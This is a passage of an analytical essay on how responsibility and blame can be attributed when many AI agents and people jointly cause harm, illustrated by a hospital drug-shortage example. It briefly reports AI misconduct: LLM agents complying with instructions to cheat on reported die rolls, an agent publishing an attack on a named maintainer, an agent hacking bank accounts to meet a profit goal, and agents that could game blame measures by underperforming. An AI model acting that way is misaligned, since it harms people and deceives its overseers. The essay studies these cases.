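- An agent that changes its behaviour so that the team does at least as well, while the others carry on as before, does not get more blame.

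The Shapley value has the first three properties but lacks the fourth. In a grid experiment, one agent steers and a second can override it, which incurs a penalty. The second agent did not receive the least blame when it responded best to its partner's actual behavior, because the Shapley value also counts how it would have performed with a better partner, and overriding a partner that makes few mistakes is wasteful. An agent that wanted to reduce its Shapley blame might therefore have a reason to help its real team less.

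| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame adds up to the whole gap | No | Yes | Only to an average over groups |
| Total blame never exceeds the gap | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal contributors get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-contributors get none | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doing better never increases an agent's blame | Yes | No | In a weaker form |

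Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made by itself. It is the but-for test in numerical form and fails in the same way. In a second experiment, four agents all made the wrong choice. When at least two had to switch before the team did better, the method assigned no blame. When one switch was enough, it assigned each agent blame for the full loss, so the total blame exceeded the loss. Average participation is the researchers' own compromise, which leaves some of the gap unassigned in order to satisfy a weaker form of the fourth property.

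An investigator may also be unsure how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, a rule they name after William Blackstone's saying that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Methods that follow this rule assign less total blame as uncertainty grows. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that there is "no single best choice" of method, so whoever commissions an inquiry has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

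### Harms that depend on chance

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value where chance also affects the outcome. For example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, and they collide if neither stops. When the first car brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time; when the second brakes, it fails 60% of the time. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

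Even if both cars had braked, the risk of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. Mu and Najib assign this part to nobody and divide the remaining 0.88 between the cars. The risk would have been 0.6 if only the second car had braked and 0.2 if only the first had. Each car's share is the increase in risk from its failure to brake, averaged over the two orders in which the failures can be counted. The first car's share is therefore ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is 0.24.

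The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. That is a sensible way to measure who could have reduced the risk most. It would be an odd way to judge the cars' owners, because the owner who fitted better tyres would be blamed more. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

A stricter approach holds a party responsible only if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) begins with this definition. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg in the river will kill the fish. If the factories decide simultaneously whether to dump their pollutant, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may dump. The fish can therefore die without either factory being responsible under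 this definition.

The result changes if A decides first and B sees what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible because it could have guaranteed that the fish survived. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and A could not have guaranteed their survival because B might have dumped, so neither is responsible in the ordinary way. But A could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any deaths, because if it had held back, only B could have killed the fish. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible in the ordinary way, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

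With three factories, there may be cases where nobody has even second-order responsibility, and a third order is needed. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in sequence and knowing the earlier actions, and the harm was avoidable, somebody is responsible at order *n* or below.

This result does not help in the shortage example, because none of the hospitals knew about the other orders. Suppose they order in turn and can see the earlier orders. If all five order 30 units, no hospital has first-order responsibility. Even the fourth, which raises the total from 90 to 120, could not have guaranteed the clinic its drug, because the fifth might have ordered instead. The first four have second-order responsibility, because if any of them had held back, some hospital would have been responsible for any shortage that followed. The fifth does not, because the clinic's supply was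 already gone. Letting hospitals that order in turn see the earlier orders would therefore give an investigator someone to question.

Checking a system in advance is much harder. Jiang and Naumov show that deciding whether somebody is always responsible, at some order up to *d*, is Π₂*d*₊₁-complete. This means the question has the form "for every set of actions, is there an action such that, for every later action ...", with 2*d* + 1 alternating layers, and is as hard as any question of that form. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, even when *d* is 1.

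It is also a lot to ask one party among thousands to guarantee an outcome. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees judge fault by a weaker condition, which is whether a party failed to take the most effective action to prevent the harm.

### What an investigator has to supply

All of these calculations start from a causal model, a list of parties and a baseline, meaning what each party would or should have done instead. The shortage example specifies all three, but in a real agent ecosystem the investigator has to choose them, and that choice often determines how much each party is found to have contributed.

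The model must predict what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as whether the other agents would have noticed the spare stock and ordered more if one hospital had held back. Records of what did happen may not settle this. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) points out that several causal models can fit the same behaviour equally well and still give different predictions for an alternative action. Rerunning the agents could help a company that controls all of them, though nobody can rerun a market, and Shah's software works only with imitation tools because a real order or refund has effects outside the test. Even a good model soon requires a lot of computation, since an exact Shapley value needs a figure for every possible group of parties, and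 20 parties form more than a million groups.

Leaving a party out of the analysis shifts its share of the responsibility to the others. In Sharma's simulation, a lost message could lead a payment program to close a case wrongly. A method that considered only the program's own steps had no way to name a message as the cause, so it identified none of the message faults and attributed to the program $114,383.40 in losses that those faults had caused.

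Suppose that in the shortage example a single developer wrote the ordering rule for all five agents, and that a more cautious rule would have limited each order to 20 units. The developer could then have prevented the shortage alone, so it passes the but-for test, which no hospital does. If the investigator adds the developer as a sixth party, the developer's Shapley share is 1/3 and each hospital's falls from 1/5 to 2/15, although the hospitals' conduct has not changed.

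Parties can also exploit the way an investigator counts them. If the hospital that ordered 60 units had instead ordered 30 through each of two accounts, an investigator who counted accounts would see five equal orders. The hospital would no longer count as a but-for cause, each account's degree of responsibility would be 1/2, and the two accounts' combined Shapley share would be 2/5 instead of 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed their 2022 measures to prevent a related trick, in which an agent lowers its score by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. These measures work only if the investigator knows which actions belong to the same agent.

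The baseline is the most contentious choice. The calculations so far compare each order with no order at all, but no one thinks a hospital should order nothing. Suppose each of the four hospitals in the second version should have taken an equal share of the 100 available units, which is 25. All four exceeded that, and any one of them would have caused a shortage even if the others had kept to 25. Each hospital's Shapley value is now 1/4, whether it ordered 60 units or 30. If the investigator measures how many units the clinic lacked instead of whether it went short, the large order accounts for 35 of the 50 missing units and each of the others for 5. The large hospital's share is therefore a half, a quarter or 70%, depending on the baseline and the measure of harm, neither of which can be read from the logs.

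The researchers use different baselines too. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare a team with its best possible joint behaviour, which makes sense only if the members want the same thing. Mu and Najib assume that everyone outside the group under examination would do their utmost to prevent the harm. Sharma uses the best available program that has no inside information, and acknowledges that with a stronger one, some of the loss now counted as unavoidable would be attributed to the program being assessed. Each baseline depends partly on a judgement about how much care to expect, which cannot be settled by calculation.

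Even when the model, list and baseline are agreed, a party's share of the harm does not show how much it was at fault. One of the five original hospitals might have ordered its 30 units to resell them at a profit, knowing that the clinic would go short, while another also knew this but ordered because its own patients would otherwise die. The two would have the same degree of responsibility, the same degree of blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense, and the same Shapley share of 1/5.

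## Judging which people were at fault

The hospital that bought drugs to resell seems far more blameworthy than the one that bought them for dying patients, although both contributed equally to the shortage. Blame also depends on what a person knew, or could have found out, and on whether they were free to act otherwise. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) treats causing the outcome as a yes-or-no requirement for blame, whereas knowledge and freedom can also determine how much blame a person deserves.

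### Four common excuses

"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often true in organisations, where one employee can usually replace another, and it is true of each of the five hospitals. Thompson replies that anyone who uses this excuse passes responsibility to whoever would have acted instead. Since that person could use the same excuse, accepting it would leave nobody responsible. He therefore relaxes the but-for test when a harm had more causes than it needed, much as the NESS test does.

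Some versions of the excuse do succeed. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on Thompson's 1980 essay, mentions faults with fairly harmless consequences and cases where the replacement would have done worse. Its example of the latter is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out someone who would do more harm. A hospital would have to show that another buyer would have wasted the drug, not merely taken it.

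Whether "I only advised" is a good excuse depends on what the adviser did. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, considers three defenses: that advisers do not cause the decision, that they do not intend its results, and that their role protects them. He thinks each may contribute something to a full account of responsibility, but none is enough alone. A developer could say "I only advised" if its agent only recommends orders and a pharmacist approves them. This is a good excuse if the pharmacist can see the reasons for a recommendation and has time to reject it, but a poor one if the developer knows that pharmacists approve almost everything.

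Ignorance excuses a person unless it was deliberate or negligent. Thompson thinks what counts as negligent in a large organisation should depend partly on how much the outcome matters to society. On that view, a hospital buying a scarce medicine has to find out more than an office buying paper.

"I had no choice" is rarely literally true. Officials who say it usually mean that they did not choose their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Thompson would judge them on the options they had. US regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, for example, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety.

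The excuse may also hold for one decision and fail for an earlier one. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, recounts Thompson's judgement of Abe Beame, the mayor of New York during its fiscal crisis. Thompson judged that Beame was not really to blame for the measures he had to take as mayor, but that he bore a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to the crisis, because he had previously been the city's controller and budget director. Similarly, a hospital may have had no choice on the morning its patients needed the drug, but it may have had months beforehand to ask the distributor for a reserve.

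An excuse that does not clear someone can still reduce their blame. In Thompson's account, as Dobel describes it, people who fought a policy are less responsible than those who pushed it, and responsibility increases with a person's knowledge or resources. Someone who knows about a harm but cannot stop it still has to try to persuade those who can. An engineer who was overruled after warning the developer that its ordering rule ignored scarcity would therefore be less to blame than one who kept quiet.

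### Narrower outcomes and foreseeable patterns

Thompson suggests two ways to find responsible people when no one seems responsible for the whole harm. One is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Investigators may find no individual who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but they may well find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well.

The other idea is to expect people to foresee patterns of mistakes. For instance, an executive could be expected to foresee that crews are likely to neglect procedures when the company gives them strong incentives to finish quickly, even if the executive couldn't predict which crew or which procedure. An investigator could apply both ideas to the operator and the developer in the shortage example, given a few more facts.

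| | Operator (a hospital) | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower outcome | It let the agent order any amount of a scarce drug without review | It sold an ordering rule that ignored other buyers' needs |
| Pattern it should have foreseen | Buyers stock up when they expect a shortage | Many copies of one rule act at the same time |
| What might still excuse it | It had no way to learn that the drug was scarce | The hospitals had changed the rule against its advice |

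The same approach applies to the AI agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. Even if the anonymous operator was telling the truth and neither ordered the post nor read it, they let an agent that could rewrite its own personality publish posts about named people without review. They could have expected that some posts might be abusive without foreseeing an attack on this particular maintainer. It is harder to say what the companies that supplied the models should have foreseen, because each saw only part of what the agent did.

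Both ideas have limits. A hospital that gave its agent too much freedom is at fault for doing so, but that alone does not make it responsible for every patient who went untreated. A pattern can also be too broad to support blame, since anyone can foresee that software sometimes fails. It has to be specific enough to suggest a precaution, such as a limit on orders when stock is low.

### Choosing not to know

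Deliberate ignorance is no excuse, but it is hard to prove. AI agents make it easier to stay ignorant, because a person can ask for a result without saying how to get it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

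In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine. Some delegators wrote a rule for each number, others chose one of three example datasets to train the machine, and others still set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study of 801 people, delegation was optional and the results were very similar.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
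|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | About 50% |
| Gave a machine a goal using the dial | About 15% |

The people who chose dishonest data probably knew what they were doing. When the researchers asked a separate group how a machine trained on each dataset would behave, the most common answers were correct. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the difference, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents. Still, the experiment is evidence against an operator who sets an agent to maximise profit and later claims not to have known how it might do so.

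In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more often than humans. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, although they had a financial incentive to comply. The machines, which ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the task reduced their compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often. But an operator who replaces staff with agents may lose people who would have refused to cheat, and should check whether another safeguard has replaced them.

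### Whether a person could have avoided contributing

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, use game theory to make "could have done otherwise" precise. On their definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if two things are true:

- Their action was a cause of it under the NESS test.
- They had an eligible alternative with a higher *avoidance potential*.

An action's avoidance potential is the number of feasible combinations of other people's actions in which it would not be a cause of the outcome. A combination is feasible if rational people might act that way in the circumstances. An alternative action is eligible if others could reasonably demand it. A driver who gives up a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery the thief then commits, because nobody could reasonably demand that the driver risk death by refusing. Braham and van Hees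 also want to distinguish a Sunday pleasure drive in a large car from the same drive made to take a woman in labour to hospital.

Under this definition, people are not excused because someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose two snipers shoot the same victim, and the second would have fired anyway. The first could not have saved the victim, but is responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death. Braham and van Hees apply the same reasoning to herders who ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many animals. If every herder helped cause the damage, and each could reasonably have cut back far enough not to be a cause, all of them are responsible.

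The hospitals resemble the herders, but a small cut would not have been enough to stop a hospital from being a cause of the shortage. If the other four each order 30 units, a hospital that orders 20 is still a cause, because its order and three of the others add up to 110. If it orders 10, it is no longer a cause, because those four orders add up to 100, which leaves enough for the clinic. The hospital is responsible if it could reasonably have managed with 10 units, but not if its patients needed more.

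The answer changes if the hospital had reason to think the others might order only 20 units each. Ordering 20 would then have kept the total at 100, while ordering 30 would have caused a shortage. So a hospital has more reason to show restraint if it expects the others to do the same. This result is uncomfortable because a hospital can more easily defend its own greed if it expected the others to be greedy.

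### Voids and fragmented responsibility

*Voids or Fragmentation*, a later paper by Braham and van Hees, distinguishes two ways responsibility for a joint outcome can go wrong. One is a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for some feature of the outcome. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, so each has to guess between two equally likely places. If they choose differently, neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option less likely to lead to it.

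Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Suppose a hiring committee splits its votes evenly among Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for hiring a theorist but not for hiring a man, and the reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the outcome.

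Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, one person who can bring about any possible outcome. Without a dictator, some combination of choices will produce one or the other, though not every combination will. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, because responsible decision-makers have a reason to prevent the harm from happening again.

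Agent ecosystems meet some of their assumptions but not others. There is usually no dictator, although a developer whose rule controlled all five hospitals' orders could have produced a shortage or prevented one. The assumption about knowledge fits worst. In the 2009 model, people know what everyone could do and what would result from each combination of actions, and are unsure only about what the others will choose. A hospital may not know who else is ordering, how much stock is left or, if its agent learns, what that agent will order. The hospital then really chooses which agent to use and what limits to set, and the order is one of the uncertain consequences.

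Braham and van Hees describe an "epistemic void", in which everyone acts on a false but justified belief. They consider this unlikely in committees, but accept that their argument is less convincing elsewhere. Five hospitals could easily produce such a void if each had good reason to believe, wrongly, that there was enough stock. Voids may therefore be more common among agents than in committees.

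An inquiry is more likely to find fragmented responsibility if somebody had reason to know better. One hospital might be responsible for an order without a limit, the developer for a rule that ignored scarcity, and the platform for hiding the stock level. Thompson tells investigators to look for these narrower outcomes, which an inquiry could miss if it looked only for someone responsible for the whole shortage.

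### Whether AI leaves real gaps

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that AI agents create responsibility gaps. An agent with access to a credit card can hire people through online labour platforms, and a site called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise jobs to humans. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by hiring people who unknowingly help it commit a crime. Neither the user nor the workers intended a crime, the developer could not have predicted it, and the law does not treat software as having a guilty mind. Responsibility is even more diffuse when a team of agents hires the workers.

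This is mainly a gap in criminal law, where many offences require intent, but people can deserve blame without intending harm. Krook's own proposals include holding users and workers liable for recklessness, which would make sense only if some of them were at fault.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects the argument that losing control of a machine removes responsibility for what it does. In one example, a driver with epilepsy knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one. The driver had no control at that moment but is responsible for taking the risk. The chapter draws the same conclusion about a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, because civilian deaths are foreseeable even if nobody can predict when or where they will occur.

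That argument allows for a gap in responsibility when nobody could or should have foreseen the consequences. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a person has to foresee, and Thompson's idea of patterns helps here. The owner of a self-driving car can easily foresee a collision, but a hospital has far less reason to foresee a shortage caused partly by agents it has never heard of. The first harm of a new kind may therefore leave a gap. After several well-publicised shortages, hospitals and developers could hardly claim ignorance, so records of earlier incidents can help close such gaps.

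The same chapter argues that a gap may do little harm. If the purpose of blame is to prevent a repeat, a programmer may be able to fix the fault even if no one is a candidate for punishment. If the purpose is to affirm the victim's worth, a funeral can do that too. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes only that a gap is not necessarily a moral tragedy, which is plausible for a single faulty machine. It is less convincing for agents run by many companies, because there may be no programmer who can repair the whole system. Each company also has less reason to pay for its part of the repair if it expects no blame. The victim's family also cannot learn from a funeral whether anyone wronged them.

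### Blaming the nearest human

An inquiry can also make the opposite mistake and put all the blame on the person closest to the machine, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, that person was Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel to supervise the test car. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents to improve safety rather than to establish guilt, reported findings that were much broader than the prosecution's case.

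| Party | What the investigators found | Criminal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | She was looking at her phone instead of the road, which the board gave as the probable cause | She faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | It assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers poorly and did too little about their tendency to stop paying attention | A prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability in 2019 |
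| Arizona's transport department | It did not oversee the testing of self-driving cars sufficiently | None |

The board also listed Elaine Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a factor. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

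Vasquez meets Thompson's conditions for blame. Watching the road was her job, she knew why it mattered, and nothing forced her to look away. But it was a mistake to treat her fault as a full account of the crash. People commonly lose concentration when they supervise a machine that rarely needs them, and a company testing self-driving cars should have expected this. The managers who removed the second person and relied on the attention of the first may therefore also have been at fault. The findings are not enough to convict any manager, because they do not show who made those decisions or what those people knew.

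Office workers can be in a similar position. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of their jobs, an AI system made decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain them to customers. One worker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The sample is small and the researchers chose it for contrast, so it cannot show how common such jobs are. But it does illustrate a risk in the popular advice to make a named human responsible for every AI decision. A worker who can neither understand nor change a decision has a strong claim to two of the excuses, ignorance and lack of choice.

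However, people do not always blame the nearest human. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4, compared with 45 for the user. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome. This user had set a goal and left the method to the AI, whereas Vasquez was at the wheel and had a duty to intervene. That difference may explain why participants blamed the user less, although a single story cannot prove it.

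The result is worrying because participants in the die-rolling experiments cheated most when they could give a machine a goal without specifying the method. If observers then blame the machine, giving a vague instruction protects a person from blame. The story also included no developer or company for participants to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives mock jurors a more realistic choice between the user, the victim and the organisation that deployed the AI. They consider whether each party contributed to the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have done so with reasonable effort. The study treats the AI system and its deployer as one party, so jurors who blame the machine are also blaming an organisation that can pay.

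## Holding every contributor responsible without fault

An inquiry might find that all five hospitals, the developer and the platform each had a good excuse. If responsibility requires fault, nobody is then responsible for the untreated patients. In *Faultless responsibility*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) proposed treating everyone whose conduct helped to cause the harm as fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended or knew, and considering exceptions afterwards.

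### Harm from harmless actions

Floridi writes about what he calls distributed moral actions, which are good or bad results of interactions that are each morally neutral. The parties may be people, programs or teams that combine the two. Floridi had explained the idea with thresholds in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012). Most single actions do too little good or harm to matter, but some matter when combined. Most of his examples have good results, such as a British bank that gave Oxfam 25p for every £100 customers spent on a charity credit card. With some other small payments, the cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. The shortage example works the same way, but with a harmful result.

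People can intend their individual actions without intending the combined result. Each hospital intends to place its order, and together the orders cause a shortage, but the hospitals need not intend the shortage, either separately or as a group. Floridi argues that moral philosophy overlooks such harms because it aims to reward and punish individuals for what they intended. If nobody intended the result, nobody can fairly be punished for it, and there seems to be nothing left to evaluate. This criticism is a little unfair to moral philosophy, which also blames people for negligence. But some harms involve neither intent nor negligence, and the proposal is meant for those.

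He begins instead with whoever is affected. He writes that ethics can focus on the cook, the cooking or the cooked, meaning the agent, the action or those it affects. Someone who knew nothing about the hospitals could still see that the clinic's patients were worse off, and ask which parties would have to act differently for them to do better.

This requires a view about which outcomes are better, and Floridi deliberately leaves that open. He accepts that the same mechanism could turn a good outcome into a bad one. Reuther and Schumann conclude in *Responsibility of Distributed Environments with Human, Artificial and Hybrid Agents* that the parties need to define the outcome they want before they act. The hospitals would therefore need to decide whether the clinic should always get its 80 units, even when their own patients need the drug more.

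### The five steps

Floridi's procedure is short:

1. Identify the distributed action, here the shortage.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Make every agent in the network equally and maximally responsible for it by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is satisfactory.

Under step 3, each hospital is responsible for the whole shortage rather than the one-fifth share the Shapley value would give it. An override clause then lets a party reduce its responsibility, or escape it entirely by showing it had no part in the interactions that led to the harm.

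Step 2 is more controversial than Floridi thinks. He regards the first two steps as difficult in practice but conceptually uncontroversial, yet he leaves the choice of a theory of causation to later work, and that choice decides who is in the network. The but-for test would include none of the five hospitals. The NESS test would include all five, along with the distributor, which stocked only 180 units, and perhaps the doctors who prescribed the drug that month. The choice matters a great deal because everyone in the network is fully responsible and no one else is responsible at all.

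### What Floridi borrows

Back propagation is the usual method of training a neural network. The network turns an input into an output, and a program measures how far the output is from the desired one. The program then works backwards to calculate how much a small change in each connection would reduce the error, and adjusts the connections accordingly. In Floridi's comparison, the input is past events, the network is a society of agents and the output is the distributed action. Responsibility passes back from the harm to the agents, and laws, codes of conduct, incentives and social pressure adjust how the agents behave. The agents need only have some control over their own actions and be able to interact and to learn from the results.

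The comparison with back propagation doesn't support holding everyone "equally" responsible, because back propagation gives each connection its own correction, which may be zero. If the harm is simply that the clinic went short, one hospital ordering one unit fewer would change nothing, so the correction for all five would be zero. If the harm is the number of missing units, one unit fewer from any hospital would reduce it by one, so all five would get the same correction, but neither calculation makes anyone *maximally* responsible.

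Training also relies on a program that can read and adjust the whole network, but nobody can see the whole of an agent ecosystem. And a neural network may need thousands of corrections before it performs well. Its early mistakes usually waste only computing time, but each failed correction to the hospitals' ordering could leave more patients untreated.

Floridi takes from strict liability the idea that someone can be held responsible for a harm without intention or negligence, as the keeper of an animal may be when it causes damage. He draws on the legal rule without proposing to adopt it. His version is moral, covers credit for good results as well as responsibility for bad ones, and applies to each member of the network rather than to the network as a whole.

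In logic, a group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can produce it. Floridi wants all the agents to know in advance that each of them will be responsible for any harm they cause together, so that they restrain themselves and one another. If this works, the harm never happens and nobody needs to repeat the steps.

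### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the scheme with two decisions of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948, the court held that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are entirely responsible, because any of them can easily put the situation right. In a case decided in 1931, a ship had moored beside three others on the river Merwede, where three was the limit outside harbours. The court held only the fourth ship responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the other three.

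Both rulings rest on the principle that the parties who could easily correct the situation are responsible for it. Floridi extends this principle to intermediate cases. For example, one of the three moored boats might be easy to move, or two cyclists chained together might be riding to a locksmith when a third rides up. He suggests that responsibility could then be proportional to each party's ability to avoid the outcome.

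The rulings support this principle better than they support responsibility without fault. A judge could find the cyclists at fault because they could see the third rider, were subject to a published rule, and kept riding. The court also excused the three boats, although the breach required all four. Braham and van Hees, who ask whether each person had a reasonable alternative, would probably reach the same results in both cases.

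The hospitals differ from the cyclists and the boats in several ways that matter.

| | Three cyclists | Four boats | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parties see one another? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a known limit? | Two abreast | Three abreast | No |
| Would it be enough for one party to withdraw? | Yes | Yes | No, two would have to cancel |
| Who could withdraw easily? | All three | The fourth | Any hospital whose patients can wait |

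Judged by ease of correction, the platform is more responsible than the hospitals, because it sees every order and could hold stock back. So is the developer, if one company wrote the ordering rule for all five agents. But a platform could exploit this principle by not adding up the orders and then pleading that correction was difficult. An investigator should therefore also consider what a party could easily have made itself able to do.

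### Objections and replies

It seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi partly accepts this. He writes that some responsibility is tragic, and cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that people are responsible for the outcomes of their actions even when the cause was bad luck. In less tragic cases, Floridi thinks announcing the rule publicly partly makes up for the missing intention, because people know the rule before they join in.

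A warning helps only people who can act on it. Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive can resist a boss's immoral proposal, or resign over it, far more easily than a young employee can. Similarly, a large hospital may be able to buy elsewhere when a distributor's stock looks low, while a small one may have no other supplier. Floridi concludes that someone still has to evaluate the circumstances intelligently, so the five-step scheme is less automatic than it looks.

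He responds to the charge that the scheme is unrealistic by arguing that people already use a cruder version of it. They blame chief executives, generals and prime ministers for subordinates' mistakes, even when the leader knew nothing about them. Spreading responsibility across all the relevant people would refine this practice, and the more people who expect to answer for a harm, the more likely it is that one of them will call for caution. But the precedent is not encouraging because, as Thompson observed, people tend to stop looking for who is responsible once they reach the leader.

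Floridi also expects some people to become too cautious while others take advantage of them. Some cyclists may never ride in pairs, in case a third joins, and a reckless third rider can force a prudent one to drop back. He suggests three remedies:

- Hold reckless people individually responsible as well, since their behaviour was never neutral.
- Adjust the incentives, so that those who can more easily avoid the harm bear more of the responsibility.
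- Let the prudent put pressure on the imprudent, as when two cyclists complain to the third about the fine he has cost them.

The most serious worry is that people will stop taking part. If grazing one cow on a common made a herder fully responsible for ruining it, nobody would use the common, and the grass would go to waste. Floridi suggests insurance and other incentives to take reasonable risks, as well as a better understanding of each party's duty to care for what it affects, but he does not work these out in detail. The problem is acute for a hospital, because refusing to order a drug may harm its own patients more certainly than ordering it harms patients elsewhere.

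### Answering for a harm without blame

Floridi is unclear about what a faultless party is responsible for doing. At one point he describes the party as open to blame or praise for the outcome, but he later says the aim is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish anyone. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener offers a narrower idea called strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they fully met that obligation.

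His model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams: a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would insult the parents if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. They are entitled to hear from him what happened and what care he took, and to have him acknowledge his part in it. His explanation can be brief, but he owes it to them even if they already know the facts.

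Kiener agrees with Floridi that each contributor can be fully responsible, no matter how many others there are. How much a party contributed can still affect how strong its duty to answer is and whom the victims should approach first. Naoe (2025) moves further from Floridi's default of equal responsibility and proposes spreading responsibility unevenly across a network of people and artefacts.

The obligation requirement excludes many remote contributors, such as the prescribing doctors, who had no duty to guard against a shortage at another clinic. It may exclude the hospitals too. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the normal risks of that activity. A collision is a normal risk of driving, but until such shortages were well known, an untreated patient across town would hardly count as a normal risk of restocking a pharmacy.

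Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is too much responsibility, not too little. Engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, executives and users may all be answerable for one crash. Nobody has the means to hold them all answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He does not discuss Floridi, but the dilemma is worse for Floridi's scheme, which includes more people because it requires only that they helped cause the harm.

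The contributors held responsible may include the software itself. Floridi's networks include artificial agents that can learn. BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* describes a study by the philosopher Hyungrae Noh, who holds that AI agents and the people who build and use them share the duty to address harms. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, objects to calling this responsibility, because retraining a model after a harmful act is like retraining a dangerous dog. Floridi could accept that comparison, since he and Sanders had made a similar one and he cares mainly about whether the next outcome is better. But retraining a purchasing agent does not make it answer to the clinic's patients, so someone else would still have to.

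### Taking responsibility for what another agent did

Goetze also argues that strict liability "solves the wrong problem". It gives a court someone to hold liable, but does not settle whether that person deserves blame or how others should treat them. It also has no counterpart for praise. The objection about blame applies to Floridi's scheme, but the one about praise does not, because his scheme includes praise.

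Goetze's alternative is vicarious responsibility, in which one party is responsible for what another has done. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents should apologise and help to clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. A stranger at the next table has no such duty. Goetze attributes the difference to moral entanglement, meaning that it is unclear where the parents' agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are similarly entangled with their systems, because even when a system learns its own behaviour, they chose the training data and the goal and decided when training was finished. They may therefore owe victims an apology, an explanation, some form of compensation and a repaired system, even if they are not to blame.

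"Taking responsibility" can mean several things, which Goetze (2021), in *Moral Entanglement*, separates:

| Meaning | In the shortage example |
|---|---|
| Accepting fault | The developer admits that its ordering rule was careless |
| Assuming obligations | The developer, though not at fault, undertakes to explain the shortage and help the clinic |
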